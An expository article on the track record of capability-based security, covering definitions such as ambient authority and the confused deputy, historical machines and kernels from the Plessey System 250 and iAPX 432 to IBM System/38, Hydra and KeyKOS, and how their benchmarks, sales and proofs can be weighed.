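# The track record of capability-based operating systems, hardware and language runtimes

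## What a capability is and how its record can be judged

A capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource, such as a file or a region of memory, that grants the right to use it. A program in a capability system can do only what its capabilities permit. The idea dates from the 1960s, and engineers have since built it into processors, operating systems, programming languages and sandboxes, which limit what the code inside them can reach. Most computers in everyday use rely instead on access control lists (ACLs). Each ACL is attached to a resource and lists the users or programs that may use it. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) still describes ACLs as the widely adopted method and capabilities as a subject of continuing research.

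### Two ways to copy a file

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) explain the difference with two Unix commands that have the same result. A user who types `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copy program two strings of text, which carry no access rights. `cp` must therefore ask the operating system to open the files, and the system decides based on which user started the program. Since the user might have typed any name, `cp` needs permission to open every file the user can open, so a malicious version could read the user's mail.

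The other command is `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. The shell, the program that interprets the user's commands, opens both files and then gives `cat` a file descriptor for each. A file descriptor is a number that refers to an entry in a table of open files, which the kernel (the part of the operating system that runs with full hardware privilege) keeps for each running program. `cat` needs only these two descriptors. On an ordinary Unix system it also has the rest of the user's power, but if the system took that away, `cat` would still work, and a malicious version could access only the two files.

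The surplus power in this example is ambient authority, which a program has because of who runs it, without having received a reference to the resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". For example, a program that calls the Unix function `open()` does not choose a credential to present. Removing ambient authority serves the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the authority its task needs. Miller and Shapiro point out that ordinary systems already support both ambient authority and access through references, so a capability system differs from them mostly by leaving out ambient authority.

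A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorizes its use, and its holder can pass it on, whole or in a weaker form. A program can therefore get a capability only by creating the resource or by receiving the reference from a program that already holds it. Levy (1984) notes in *Capability-Based Computer Systems* that under capabilities a program cannot even name an object to which it has no access, whereas under ACLs it can try any name and the system then checks the list. Norm Hardy, an architect of the KeyKOS operating system, summarized the principle of combining naming with authorization as "don't separate designation from authority". *What Are Capabilities?* (Habitat Chronicles, 2017) praises this maxim but describes it as useful mainly to people who already understand it.

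Attenuation means making a weaker capability from a stronger one, such as a read-only capability from a read-write one. Revocation means taking authority back, which is harder because nobody can remove a capability from another program directly. The usual method, which David Redell described in 1974, is to hand over a go-between that forwards requests to the real object. The giver can later switch the go-between off, making it useless to the recipient and to anyone who got it from the recipient. Neither technique controls what a legitimate holder does with its access. If Alice may read a password file and may also talk to Bob, she can send him its contents even though he has no capability for the file.

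Something must stop programs from inventing capabilities, and designers have put the safeguard in three places.

- Tagged memory is the hardware method. As *Uninitialized Capabilities* (2020) explains, every memory location that could hold a capability has a tag that records whether it does. A program that assembles the right pattern of bits by arithmetic gets an untagged number, which the processor will not accept.
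- Kernel tables keep the capabilities out of the program's reach. The program has only a handle, the number of an entry in its own table, so a guessed number leads to nothing that it did not already hold.
- Language references do the same work in an object-capability language, where holding an object reference is the only way to affect anything outside. Such a language must forbid forged pointers and global variables that any code can change. C++ fails the first condition and Java the second, according to Miller and Shapiro. Duffy (2015), in *objects as secure capabilities*, describes Midori, a Microsoft research system that extended this method to a whole operating system with no ambient authority anywhere.

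The choice also determines most of the trusted computing base, the code and hardware that must be correct for the protection to hold. A compiler flaw breaks the protection in a language-based system but may be harmless in one that relies on kernel tables.

### Origin and the confused deputy

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) introduced the term "capability" in a design on paper for a computer shared by many people. Each computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list, and can reach only the objects on it. Each capability contains a pointer to an object and the permitted actions. For a segment of memory, these are combinations of reading, writing and executing, and a separate mark shows whether the computation owns the segment and may delete it. Programs refer to a capability by its position in the list.

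The design already let a process pass authority on and take it back. Levy's chapter *Early Capability Architectures* describes how a process could create a subordinate with an empty C-list, grant it copies of chosen entries with chosen rights, and later delete those copies. A process could also offer a protected procedure to unrelated processes. The caller passed in one capability, the procedure ran with its own C-list, and neither side could reach the other's remaining objects. A five-terminal time-sharing system at MIT was the first to include these operations, and students used it until the mid-1970s.

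The best-known argument for joining names to rights comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy 1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given a compiler a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could update a file of usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The compiler's code had been correct until Tymshare added the licence, which gave the compiler a second source of authority besides the user. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its own authority on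 behalf of someone who lacks it. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one reference to the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no reference that allowed it, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

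Miller and colleagues argue that ACLs and capabilities are not equivalent, although textbooks often present them as two views of one table. The table has a row for each user and a column for each resource, so each column is an ACL and each row is a capability list (C-list). Miller and colleagues object that the table shows rights at a single moment and omits how they change. In practice ACLs list user accounts, so a program cannot easily start another program with less authority than its own. Jerry Leichter admired their paper but called it a polemic that "cheats a bit", because it answers each supposed weakness of capabilities with an extension to the model or a new implementation. Frantz (2015) replies to him on the Cryptography mailing list. Leichter's complaint has some merit. For example, revocation through a go-between is possible in principle, but somebody has to build the go-between,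 and the extra step adds overhead that can only be measured in working systems.

### Other things that go by the same name

Linux uses the word "capability" for something else. Traditional Unix lets the superuser, root, bypass every permission check in the kernel. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided this privilege into separate units, which the manual page *capabilities(7)* describes as an attribute of each thread (one line of execution within a program). One unit, CAP_CHOWN, lets a thread change the owner of any file on the system. It refers to no particular file, and the thread does not present it with a request; the kernel only checks whether the thread has it. Such a unit is still ambient authority, though it grants only part of root's privilege. Another unit, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, is so broad that, according to the manual, it could plausibly be called "the new root". The design follows a withdrawn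 draft of POSIX, the standard programming interface of Unix-like systems.

The shared name "capability" misleads practitioners. Engineers moving the cloud software OpenStack to FreeBSD asked which rights in Capsicum, FreeBSD's capability system, matched five Linux capabilities. A reply on the FreeBSD mailing lists, *Linux capabilities to Capsicum* (2022), explains that none do. Capsicum turns file descriptors into capabilities and removes a program's ambient authority, while the five Linux capabilities together amount to full root power. One of them alone lets a program attach to the system's first process and run code there.

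File descriptors are much closer to capabilities. Miller and colleagues call them nearly equivalent, except that on Unix an ACL controls the channel through which one program sends a descriptor to another.

Work on AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools or writes code to carry out a task, has added to the confusion over the word "capability". *Agentao* (2026) uses it for any registered tool with a name, a description and some flags. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) are more careful in *Authority Is Not a String*. In their system, CapScope, the language model still names files by strings, and the surrounding software checks each request against a table of permissions. They therefore call it a reference monitor, a component that checks every request, and say it is not an object-capability system.

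### The systems

The table lists the main systems in order of date. The years up to 1981 come from Levy and mark development or introduction; those for KeyKOS and EROS are the years of the principal papers. Other accounts give some different dates. Edge (2025), in *CHERI with a Linux on top*, reports a talk in which Carl Shaw of the chip designer Codasip dated the Intel processor to 1975. Several of the latest entries are agent runtimes. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have the agent write its programs in a restricted form of the language Scala. *LACUNA* (2026) limits generated code to the capabilities in scope where it will run, and *Agent libOS* (2026) proposes a capability-controlled runtime.

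| Year | System | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor | Paper design for a shared computer, MIT |
| 1968 | CAL-TSS | Operating system, University of California, Berkeley |
| 1969 | Plessey System 250 | First industrial capability hardware and software |
| 1970 | CAP | Computer, University of Cambridge |
| 1971 | Hydra | Multiprocessor operating system, Carnegie Mellon University |
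| 1978 | IBM System/38 | First major commercial capability system |
| 1981 | Intel iAPX 432 | Object-based microprocessor |
| 1985 | KeyKOS | Operating system, Key Logic |
| 1999 | EROS | Research operating system |
| By 2003 | E | Object-capability language |
| 2009 | seL4 | Microkernel (a very small kernel) with a correctness proof |
| 2010 | Capsicum | Capability mode for FreeBSD programs |
| 2014 | CHERI | Processor extension with tagged memory |
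| 2022 | Arm Morello | Experimental CHERI processor |
| 2025 | CaMeL | Interpreter for agents that separates control flow from data |
| 2026 | TACIT | Scala-based harness from Odersky and colleagues |
| 2026 | *LACUNA* | Language-based limits on generated code |
| 2026 | *Agent libOS* | Runtime for agents |
| 2026 | CapScope | Permission tables for coding agents |

Capabilities, or close relatives of them, also appear in parts of larger products, such as the Mach kernel's message ports, Android's Binder mechanism, and the kernels of Google's Fuchsia and Huawei's HongMeng. On the web, they appear in Google Caja, Hardened JavaScript and LavaMoat, and in the system interface of WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code.

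### Measures of success and kinds of evidence

Researchers have no agreed yardstick for these systems. *SoK: Capability Operating Systems* (2026), a survey listed by the German research centre CISPA, finds that after six decades the field lacks both a systematic way to compare its operating systems and a consensus on what capabilities in them are for. Six measures allow at least a rough comparison between, say, a computer of the 1970s and a JavaScript library:

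- units in service, meaning machines, devices or installed copies;
- years in service outside the builders' own laboratory;
- cost in speed, relative to similar work without capabilities;
- cost of adapting existing software, often the share of source code that programmers must change;
- resistance to attack;
- whether application programmers work with capabilities themselves or only the system's builders do.

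A design may do well on one measure and badly on another. A phone's system software can exchange capabilities constantly while its app developers never see one, so a large number of such phones doesn't show that programmers have adopted the idea. *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (2025) raises the separate question of whether programmers could adopt CHERI.

A benchmark measures how much one implementation slows one set of tasks. In the talk that Edge reports, Shaw blames the poor performance of the iAPX 432 mainly on indirection, the extra steps needed to reach memory. CHERI stores the bounds and permissions with the pointer and avoids the C-list lookup, so the iAPX 432's timings are weak evidence about CHERI. The source of a measurement also matters. Shaw's figure for CHERI code on Codasip's own processor, an overhead below 5%, comes from the company that designed the chip.

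Porting studies count the changes that existing software needs to run with capabilities as its pointers. By Shaw's account, the KDE desktop ran on Morello after programmers changed 0.02% of its code. Dividing a program into compartments, each confined to its own set of capabilities, takes further design work, which Shaw's team had barely begun for Linux. A small number of porting changes therefore doesn't show how much work least privilege would take.

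A proof covers every case, but only within its assumptions. According to *Securing MMU-less Linux Using CHERI* (2023), the assumptions for seL4 include correct hardware and assembly code, and the system does not protect against timing channels, which leak secrets through how long operations take. Proofs that capabilities cannot do something have the same limit. In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that no unmodified capability machine could keep secret data from flowing down to less trusted users. In his example, a program with low clearance has a capability for writing to a low-security file and stores the capability in that file. A program with high clearance, which may read the file, picks up the capability and uses it to leak secrets. Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning for systems in which capabilities can travel wherever data can. The attack fails in most capability systems because they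 control the two separately.

In attack trials and security reviews, people try to break a design by experiment or by reading the code. A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists. If the attackers find none, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill, time and access, so a trial in which they know the defence and can adapt to it is stronger evidence than a fixed list of attacks. A review may find many flaws because the system is poor or because the reviewer was thorough.

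Product histories supply the units and years, and they are the only evidence of whether anyone kept a system running. They are poor evidence of causes, because price, timing and compatibility with older software affect sales as much as protection does. Vulnerability records are also hard to interpret, because popular software attracts more scrutiny and so accumulates more reported flaws. A short list may only mean that few people looked. Estimates of how many flaws capabilities would have prevented should be treated separately. Shaw cited an analysis of kernel bugs from 2022 in which memory safety or compartments could have mitigated 87% of the high-severity vulnerabilities. That figure came from classifying old bugs, and nobody had yet tested it by attacking a Linux kernel with those protections in place.

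## Benchmarks and sales: the capability computers of the 1970s and 1980s

The first capability computers enforced protection in the processor. Whenever a program read or wrote memory, the hardware checked that the program had a capability for the segment (a continuous block of memory that holds, for example, one procedure or one array), that the address was inside the segment, and that the capability allowed the operation. These checks take time, and capabilities have a reputation for being slow. Much of that reputation comes from Intel's iAPX 432, which did badly in benchmarks and sold in very small numbers. IBM's System/38 used capabilities in the same years and began a product line that IBM still sells.

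### Capability registers: the Plessey System 250 and the Cambridge CAP

The Plessey System 250 was the first working computer with capability addressing. It was part of the British company Plessey's programme for computer-controlled telephone exchanges, according to England's *Architectural Features of System 250* (1972). Levy's chapter *The Plessey System 250* gives the reliability target as an average of 50 years between failures. Up to eight processors shared one memory, and the designers intended capabilities to keep a faulty processor from damaging the others' work.

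Each System 250 processor had eight capability registers. Before a program could use a segment, it had to load a capability for that segment into one of them. In memory, a capability was 24 bits long and contained access rights and the number of an entry in a central table. During loading, the hardware looked up the entry and filled the register with the segment's starting address, its size and the program's rights. Later accesses didn't need the table. The processor added the requested offset to the starting address, compared the result with the size, and checked the rights. Any program could load these registers because, as Levy explains in *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, such hardware restricts which bit patterns can enter them. The System 250 therefore had no privileged mode, and even its operating system depended on capabilities for protection.

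Roger Needham and Maurice Wilkes began the CAP computer at Cambridge in 1970, and it went into operation in 1976. A program named a capability by its position in a list, and the processor automatically loaded a capability register that was invisible to the program. Each capability pointed to an entry in a table belonging to the running process, and that entry pointed to a capability of the parent process, which had its own table. Levy's chapter *The Cambridge CAP Computer* explains that CAP needed the registers because, without them, an ordinary user program would make four extra memory references to reach a word. A unit with 64 registers kept recently used capabilities and their final addresses, so most accesses avoided these extra references.

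The chain let a parent process control its children without calling the operating system. The designers later felt they had overemphasized this feature, since the working system used only two levels of processes. The chain also made capabilities hard to share, because each one referred to a table that only its own process used. Even so, CAP had compilers and a file system, and Cambridge used it for research and as a computing service. The machine's main inefficiency came from its tree of processes, which capabilities do not require.

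### One memory access on the iAPX 432

Intel started designing the 432 in 1975, aiming to implement in hardware a system much like Hydra, Carnegie Mellon's capability-based operating system. The chips took more than 100 person-years to design and lay out, according to Levy's chapter *The Intel iAPX 432*. The main processor occupied two chips with over 160,000 components between them. It did work that operating systems normally do in software, such as scheduling processes and passing messages.

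Intel called a capability an access descriptor. To read one byte from a segment, the processor went through these steps:

1. The instruction gave the position of an access descriptor and the distance of the byte from the start of the segment's data. The processor fetched the descriptor, which had to be in one of four objects that the running procedure could address at that moment.
2. The 32-bit access descriptor contained rights and two 12-bit numbers. The processor used the first number to find an entry in the Object Table Directory, of which the whole system had only one. The entry gave the location of an object table.
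3. The second number selected a 16-byte entry in that object table. This entry, the object descriptor, recorded where the segment was in memory, how long it was and what type of object it represented.
4. The processor compared the requested distance with the segment's length and the requested operation with the rights in the access descriptor.
5. If both checks succeeded, the processor added the distance to the segment's starting address and read the byte.

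The access could need four memory references, one each for the access descriptor, the directory, the object table and the byte itself. Levy notes that all but the first are comparable to the overhead of any conventional virtual memory system, and that small on-chip caches stored recent translations. Each object had a single object descriptor, however many access descriptors referred to it, so the operating system could move a segment by updating one entry.

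To prevent forgery, the 432 divided each segment into a part for data and a part for access descriptors. A program could copy the bits of an access descriptor into the data part to inspect them, but it could not use the copy as a capability. The hardware also prevented programs from storing an access descriptor in a segment that would outlive the object it referred to. Otherwise, a leftover descriptor might have given access to a new object that reused the old table entry.

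Procedure calls were slower than single accesses. On every call the processor built a new "context object", which determined everything the called procedure could reach. It did this even when the caller and the called procedure belonged to the same module and had access to nearly the same objects. A call took 300 microseconds on early prototypes. Intel later cut this to less than 100 microseconds, partly by having the operating system set aside memory for contexts in advance.

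### The benchmarks of 1982

In June 1982 Hansen and colleagues at Berkeley published *A Performance Evaluation of the Intel iAPX 432*, which compared the processor with Intel's own 8086, Motorola's 68000 and the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation. The 432 ran its programs in Ada, the language Intel had designed it for. It took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX on small programs such as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, according to a summary of the published results in *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985). It was also much slower than the 8086, which Intel had intended only as a stopgap, according to *the complex history of intel i960 risc* (2023).

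Four months later, Intel used the Berkeley programs in its own marketing, so it evidently saw some value in them as a measure of speed. Its *iAPX 186 286 Benchmark Report* (1982) included them among the tests on which Intel's newer 186 and 286 processors outperformed the 68000.

These benchmarks were a poor match for the 432's purpose, however. Intel had built it for large systems with many processes and several processors, and small programs make little use of those features. Some of the benchmarks consist mostly of procedure calls, the 432's slowest common operation. Colwell and colleagues found that, on the 68000, calls and returns accounted for over 90% of the memory accesses in the Towers of Hanoi program. Using the VAX as a reference also meant comparing a microprocessor with a much larger machine. The benchmarks show that the 432 was slow at this kind of work, but not why, because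 it differed from its competitors in many ways besides capabilities.

### What made the 432 slow

Robert Colwell investigated the causes in doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon. He and his colleagues ran the benchmarks on Intel's simulator of the 432, which recorded what the processor did in every clock cycle. This let them change one feature at a time and estimate its effect. The simulator was too unwieldy for large programs, so the study covered the same kind of small program on which the 432 had first performed poorly.

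The 1985 article gives some of the results, and a longer paper, *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432* (1988), gives further estimates, which Smotherman summarizes in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*. The figures below overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Cause | Estimated effect | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Weak compiler | 25–35% of throughput lost | Smotherman |
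| Weaknesses in the instruction set | A further 5–10% lost | Smotherman |
| Waiting for memory | 25–40% of the processor's time | Colwell and colleagues |
| Waiting for the instruction decoder | 3% of the processor's time | Colwell and colleagues |
| A protected context for every call | Dhrystone, a standard benchmark, would run 20% faster with unprotected calls where appropriate | Colwell and colleagues |
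| The 432's style of object orientation, after all proposed repairs | Slower by a factor of two to three | Smotherman |

The compiler did almost no optimization. It often recalculated values the program had already computed, and it made the processor change its set of addressable objects unnecessarily. Intel could have improved the compiler without changing the chip.

The long waits for memory had several causes. The 432 had no data registers or data cache, so it had to go to memory for values that other processors would have kept close by. Its instructions could contain no constants except zero and one. Addresses and data alternated on the same 16 pins, and Intel's standard development system connected the processor to memory through a slow bus designed for reliability. Colwell and colleagues proposed data registers, 32-bit buses and a cache for access descriptors, among other changes. They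 expected these to improve performance well beyond what a better compiler could achieve.

These estimates allow a rough test of the lesson that capabilities are slow. A good compiler and a better instruction set would have made the 432 about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, so instead of taking 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX, it would have taken roughly 6 to 14 times as long. If Intel had left those faults in place and removed only the twofold to threefold slowdown from object orientation, the 432 would have taken about 3 to 10 times as long. The estimates come from different benchmarks and versions of the chip, so the exact numbers mean little, but on any reading the 432 would have been a slow processor even without capabilities.

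A factor of two to three is still a large slowdown, and most buyers would have rejected a processor that ran at half or a third of its rivals' speed. Such a slowdown is also hard to reconcile with Colwell's later statements. In 1995 newsgroup posts, which Smotherman reproduces, he wrote that the slowness was not intrinsic to the design philosophy and that the 432 "got some basic things wrong". The slowdown is specific to the 432's design, though, in which even the processors were objects and every call received a new protected context. The System 250 had capabilities without most of these features.

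Colwell also disagreed with the common view that the 432 performed poorly because of the indirection involved in reaching memory. Carl Shaw, for example, attributes the poor performance mainly to indirection. The computer designer Gordon Bell had made a similar argument decades earlier, saying that the address cache had only four entries and that after a miss the processor had to follow seven levels of indirection. Colwell replied that many simulations had never shown this effect. The simulations are better evidence than an inspection of the design, at least for small programs, which use few segments at a time. They did not cover large programs, which would have put more strain on a four-entry cache.

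A stronger defence of the common view is that capabilities caused some of the other faults. Cantrill, in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, argues that the object model took up so much of the chip, and probably of the designers' attention, that Intel had to cut ordinary features such as registers and caches. Colwell had attributed the poor performance largely to "artifacts" of the implementation rather than to the concepts behind it; Cantrill thinks the concepts produced the artifacts. Smith (2015), in *resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor*, takes a position between the two. He considers the slowdown from the architecture small compared with that from hardware choices, but attributes some of those choices to the size of chip that manufacturers could make in the late 1970s. If Cantrill is right, the object model slowed the 432 by more than a factor of two to three, but much of that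 slowdown came from the shortage of space, and a designer with more transistors could include both the protection and the registers.

Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) reports that an enthusiast programmed a working 432 to calculate 2,048 digits of pi, and that an 8086 took 2.5 times as long with the same algorithm. This reverses the ranking from the 1980s. The enthusiast chose the faster of the 432's addressing methods, and the 432 can do arithmetic on 32 bits at once, whereas the 8086 works on 16. In an online discussion of the same title, opened by spc476, David Chisnall called such a benchmark quite misleading, because calculating pi is almost entirely arithmetic and involves no memory management. His objection is sound as regards the 432's general speed, but the result fits Colwell's analysis, because the 432 performed respectably when the program avoided the compiler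 and most of the slow operations.

### Sales of the 432

Intel announced the 432 in its annual report for 1981 under the heading "The Micromainframe Arrives". The processor was years late, and customers showed little interest. Just over 100 systems had reached universities and customers by 1983, which Levy calls a small number by microprocessor standards. Colwell later estimated that Intel spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the project.

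Levy attributes the 432's commercial problems partly to Intel's decision to market it before the hardware and software were ready. Colwell thought low performance was at least part of the reason. Neither explanation depends on what customers thought of capabilities, and few customers can have used the 432 long enough to form a view.

### Tagged pointers and single-level store on the System/38

IBM announced the System/38 in 1978 and delivered the first machines in 1980. Engineers in Rochester, Minnesota, had adapted ideas from IBM's Future System project, and they aimed the computer at businesses that needed databases and transaction processing. At first, customers could program it only in the business languages COBOL and RPG III. In the chapter *The IBM System/38*, Levy finds it interesting that IBM had applied such an advanced architecture to such a traditional product.

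IBM called its capabilities pointers. Each took up 16 bytes, and programs could store them among ordinary data, which neither the System 250 nor CAP permitted. The hardware made this safe with tagged memory, which had one hidden tag bit for every 32-bit word. When a valid instruction stored a pointer, the hardware set the tags of the four words it occupied. If an ordinary data instruction later changed any of these words, the hardware cleared that word's tag, and the pointer stopped working. Pointers also had to begin at an address divisible by 16. Otherwise a program could have combined the second half of one pointer with the first half of the next, and all four tags would have been set.

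The tags also had to be saved to disk. Each disk page held 512 bytes of data and an 8-byte header that recorded whether the page contained any pointers. If it did, the system stored the tags in unused space inside the first pointer on the page and restored them when it read the page back into memory.

The System/38 needed no ordinary file system, because its single-level store made memory and disk appear as one very large memory. Every object had a permanent place in a 64-bit address space, and the machine moved data between memory and disk without involving the program. It never reused the identifier of a deleted object, so an old pointer to that object caused an error instead of giving access to a newer one. The 432 had far fewer identifiers and had to reuse them, so it needed its rule about descriptor lifetimes.

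This design had drawbacks too. A System/38 pointer was four times as large as an access descriptor on the 432. The operating system and related products had about 900,000 lines of code, and the layers beneath them had another 400,000. The single-level store also made it harder for a database to guarantee that a change had reached the disk, so IBM added an attribute that set how often the system backed up an object.

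### The machine interface and the line to IBM i

Compilers for the System/38 produced code in an intermediate language, the machine interface, which the system translated into the processor's own instructions when it created the program. IBM could therefore change the hardware without changing this language. The interface had no registers, for instance, so programs could not depend on how many the processor had. Levy names independence from the hardware as a major goal of the design. IBM was already moving functions between layers on newer models in the early 1980s.

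IBM replaced the System/38 with the AS/400 in 1988. In 1995 it moved the line to 64-bit PowerPC-family processors. Customers could have their existing programs retranslated for the new hardware, except those whose owners had discarded the intermediate code. Today the operating system is called IBM i and runs on IBM's Power servers. The line has been in commercial service for 46 years, counting from the first deliveries.

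That record is exceptional, but the machine interface deserves more of the credit than the capabilities do, because a company could build such an interface around ordinary pointers and still move old programs to a new processor. The record does establish that tagged pointers were reliable enough, and their overhead low enough, for a business computer. The System/38 and the 432 both used elaborate objects and needed several steps to find an address. Levy's chapter *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* concludes that there is "probably no inherent reason" why a capability-based system should be slower than a conventional one. In Levy's view, caches can hide most of the addressing delay, as they do in other virtual memory systems. The drawbacks Levy lists still include the storage that capabilities use, the work of finding objects that no capability refers to any more, and the overhead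 of protected calls. Colwell's measurements also found the overhead of object protection in the calls.

### Authority in pointers or in lists

The System/38 had two kinds of pointer. Authorized pointers carried access rights, which made them capabilities in the full sense. Unauthorized pointers only identified an object, so when a program used one, the system first checked what the object's owner allowed everyone to do. If that was not enough, it checked the profile of the user running the program, which listed the objects the user owned and those to which other owners had granted the user access.

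The system had both kinds of pointer so that owners could revoke access. An authorized pointer was faster because the system skipped the search of the profile, but it remained valid for as long as the object existed, and the owner could not revoke it. With unauthorized pointers, an owner could revoke access by changing the other user's profile and could also look up who had access to an object. Levy found no other machine in the book whose designers had tried to support revocation. Owners chose which kind to use for each object, and only a user with management rights over an object could create an authorized pointer to it.

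Programs could not forge unauthorized pointers, but a program that used one relied on its user's ambient authority. They also made sharing harder. To give another user a tree of linked segments, the owner had to grant access to each segment separately, whereas authorized pointers would have included the access rights.

The same profiles made a confused deputy possible. The owner of a System/38 program could let it keep the owner's authority while it ran for somebody else, which IBM called profile adoption. The program then had the authority of both the owner and the caller, as Tymshare's compiler did. If a caller passed it an unauthorized pointer to an object that only the owner could change, the system would find the necessary permission in the owner's profile and allow the change. An authorized pointer would have prevented the mistake.

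IBM had thus begun to move authority from pointers into lists on the System/38 itself, because it needed a way to revoke access. Levy's account appeared four years before the AS/400, so it doesn't show how much authority later models kept in their pointers. IBM i is still a capability system only to the extent that its pointers carry their own rights, as those of the System 250 did. If the rights are in a profile instead, the system decides access from a list, and the tags guarantee only that a program has not forged the pointer.

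## Research kernels built and timed: Hydra, KeyKOS and EROS

The System/38 and the 432 used special hardware to protect capabilities. Hydra, KeyKOS and EROS ran on ordinary processors, and their kernels protected capabilities instead. A protected procedure call on Hydra took tens of milliseconds in 1977. By 1999 EROS was faster than Linux at most of the basic operations its designers timed. None of the three systems came into wide use.

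### Hydra: objects, procedures and amplified rights

Carnegie Mellon built Hydra between 1971 and 1977 as the kernel for C.mmp, a computer in which up to 16 PDP-11 minicomputers shared one memory. *HYDRA/C.mmp* (Wulf, Levin and Harbison, 1981) is the builders' own account. The builders wanted ordinary users to be able to write file systems, schedulers and other parts of an operating system without changing the kernel. Hydra used capabilities to protect the data of these programs from other users' programs.

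Everything a Hydra program could use was an object with a unique name, a type, some ordinary data and a C-list, which could hold capabilities for other objects. A user who needed a new kind of resource defined a new type and wrote procedures to operate on it. Each procedure had its own C-list. When a program called a procedure, the kernel created an object called a local name space, which held the procedure's own capabilities and those the caller had passed to it. The procedure could reach only the objects these capabilities referred to and any others reachable through them.

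This arrangement posed a problem for a file system. Users must not be able to alter the disk addresses inside a file object, but the procedure that reads the file needs them. Hydra's solution was rights amplification. The procedure's C-list contained a template, which specified a type, the rights the caller had to have and the rights the procedure would receive. When a user passed a file capability to the procedure, the kernel did the following:

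1. It compared the object's type with the type in the template, and the call failed if they differed.
2. It checked that the user's capability included all the required rights.
3. It put a new capability for the same file into the local name space, with the rights listed in the template. The user's own capability did not change.

Amplification made procedures powerful, so Hydra had some rights that amplification could not restore. If the caller removed the modify right from a capability, the procedure could not change the object. Removing another right prevented the procedure from keeping the capability after the call. Hydra also offered confinement, which prevented a program from leaking the data it worked on. When a caller asked for a confined call, the kernel removed the modify right from every capability the procedure had brought with it, so the procedure had no place of its own to store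 what it read.

*Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson, 1975) described a mechanism for revocation. In 1981, Wulf and colleagues listed revocation among the problems they had not addressed and said they would have liked to see such a scheme in use.

### The cost and use of Hydra

In measurements from 1977, the average Hydra call took about 70 milliseconds, of which creating an object took about 30. Faster processors and better code later reduced the call to between 20 and 30 milliseconds, or roughly 7,000 to 11,000 instructions at the speeds given elsewhere in the book. Wulf and colleagues blame their implementation rather than capabilities themselves, because the fastest capability operations took barely longer than entering the kernel.

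The effect on users depended on the work. A speech recognition program that made few kernel calls ran at practically full speed. When people opened and closed text editors or printed a file, the processors spent about half their time in the kernel. Hydra was designed for programs divided into small protected procedures, and Levy's chapter *The Hydra System* points out that slow calls discourage programmers from dividing their work this way. In Hydra's own file system, for example, programs read and wrote files by sending messages to a separate process, because a protected call for every read would have been too slow.

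C.mmp seldom had more than about a dozen users at a time. They regularly used type checking and amplification, but mostly to structure their programs well. Hardly anyone used confinement except as an experiment. Programmers also gave most procedures all rights to the objects they handled, because that was easier than working out which rights the procedures needed. Hydra is therefore good evidence that programmers can build an operating system from typed objects and capabilities, but weaker evidence about least privilege, since people in a research laboratory had few secrets to protect.

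Wulf and colleagues regret being preoccupied with Hydra's protection mechanism and neglecting the user interface. Editors, debuggers and compilers arrived too late to attract users, who might have written more software. Hydra never became the preferred system of programmers at Carnegie Mellon, and the university dismantled C.mmp, the multiprocessor it ran on, in March 1980.

### CAL-TSS: a kernel without an operating system

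CAL-TSS, an earlier time-sharing system, had gone wrong in the same way. The University of California, Berkeley, began the project in 1968 for a Control Data 6400 computer and ended it in November 1971, when the money ran out. *Reflections on an Operating System Design* (Lampson and Sturgis, 1976) reports that after three years the system was neither efficient enough nor usable enough for the computer center to put it into service. The designers had thought the hardware could serve 200 people doing light work, but CAL-TSS could support about 15.

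Lampson and Sturgis give three reasons. The system contained many untested ideas, and the team had no time to rewrite the parts that performed badly. The managers were inexperienced and often directed effort towards whatever looked interesting. The team also had not realized that "a kernel is not the same thing as an operating system", so it greatly underestimated the work of making the system usable by ordinary programmers. Lampson and Sturgis thought Hydra's developers were making the same mistake, and five years later those developers said so themselves.

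"Reflections on an Operating System Design" calls capabilities very successful except for one difficulty. The CAL-TSS kernel treated the disk as an ordinary device and could not guarantee that a capability would come back from it unaltered, so it did not allow capabilities to be stored there. A higher layer worked around this with permanent name tags and a table that matched each tag to a capability. This table was lost every time the system stopped, which happened at least once a day.

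### KeyKOS: keys, nodes and domains

KeyKOS solved the disk problem by making almost everything in the system permanent. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986), written by its developers at Key Logic, describes the system. KeyKOS ran on IBM and Amdahl mainframes, and its capabilities were called keys.

The kernel stored everything in pages, which held 4,096 bytes of data or program code and no keys, and nodes, which had 16 slots that held only keys. A program therefore could never create a key by writing bytes. A domain, the nearest thing in KeyKOS to a running program, consisted of three nodes. One held the keys that defined the domain, such as the key to its memory. Another held the processor's register contents, and the third held the keys the program could use, which it identified by slot number.

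A domain acted on anything outside its own memory by invoking a key. To request a service from another domain, it invoked a key to that domain and sent a message with up to four keys and some data. The kernel also created a resume key, which let the other domain reply once. The recipient gained no authority over the sender apart from the keys in the message, and it could not identify the sender.

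A KeyKOS invocation took about 200 instructions, and a Hydra call took some 35 to 50 times as many. Instructions on the two machines did different amounts of work, but Hydra also created a new local name space for each call, whereas a KeyKOS domain already existed and kept its state between messages.

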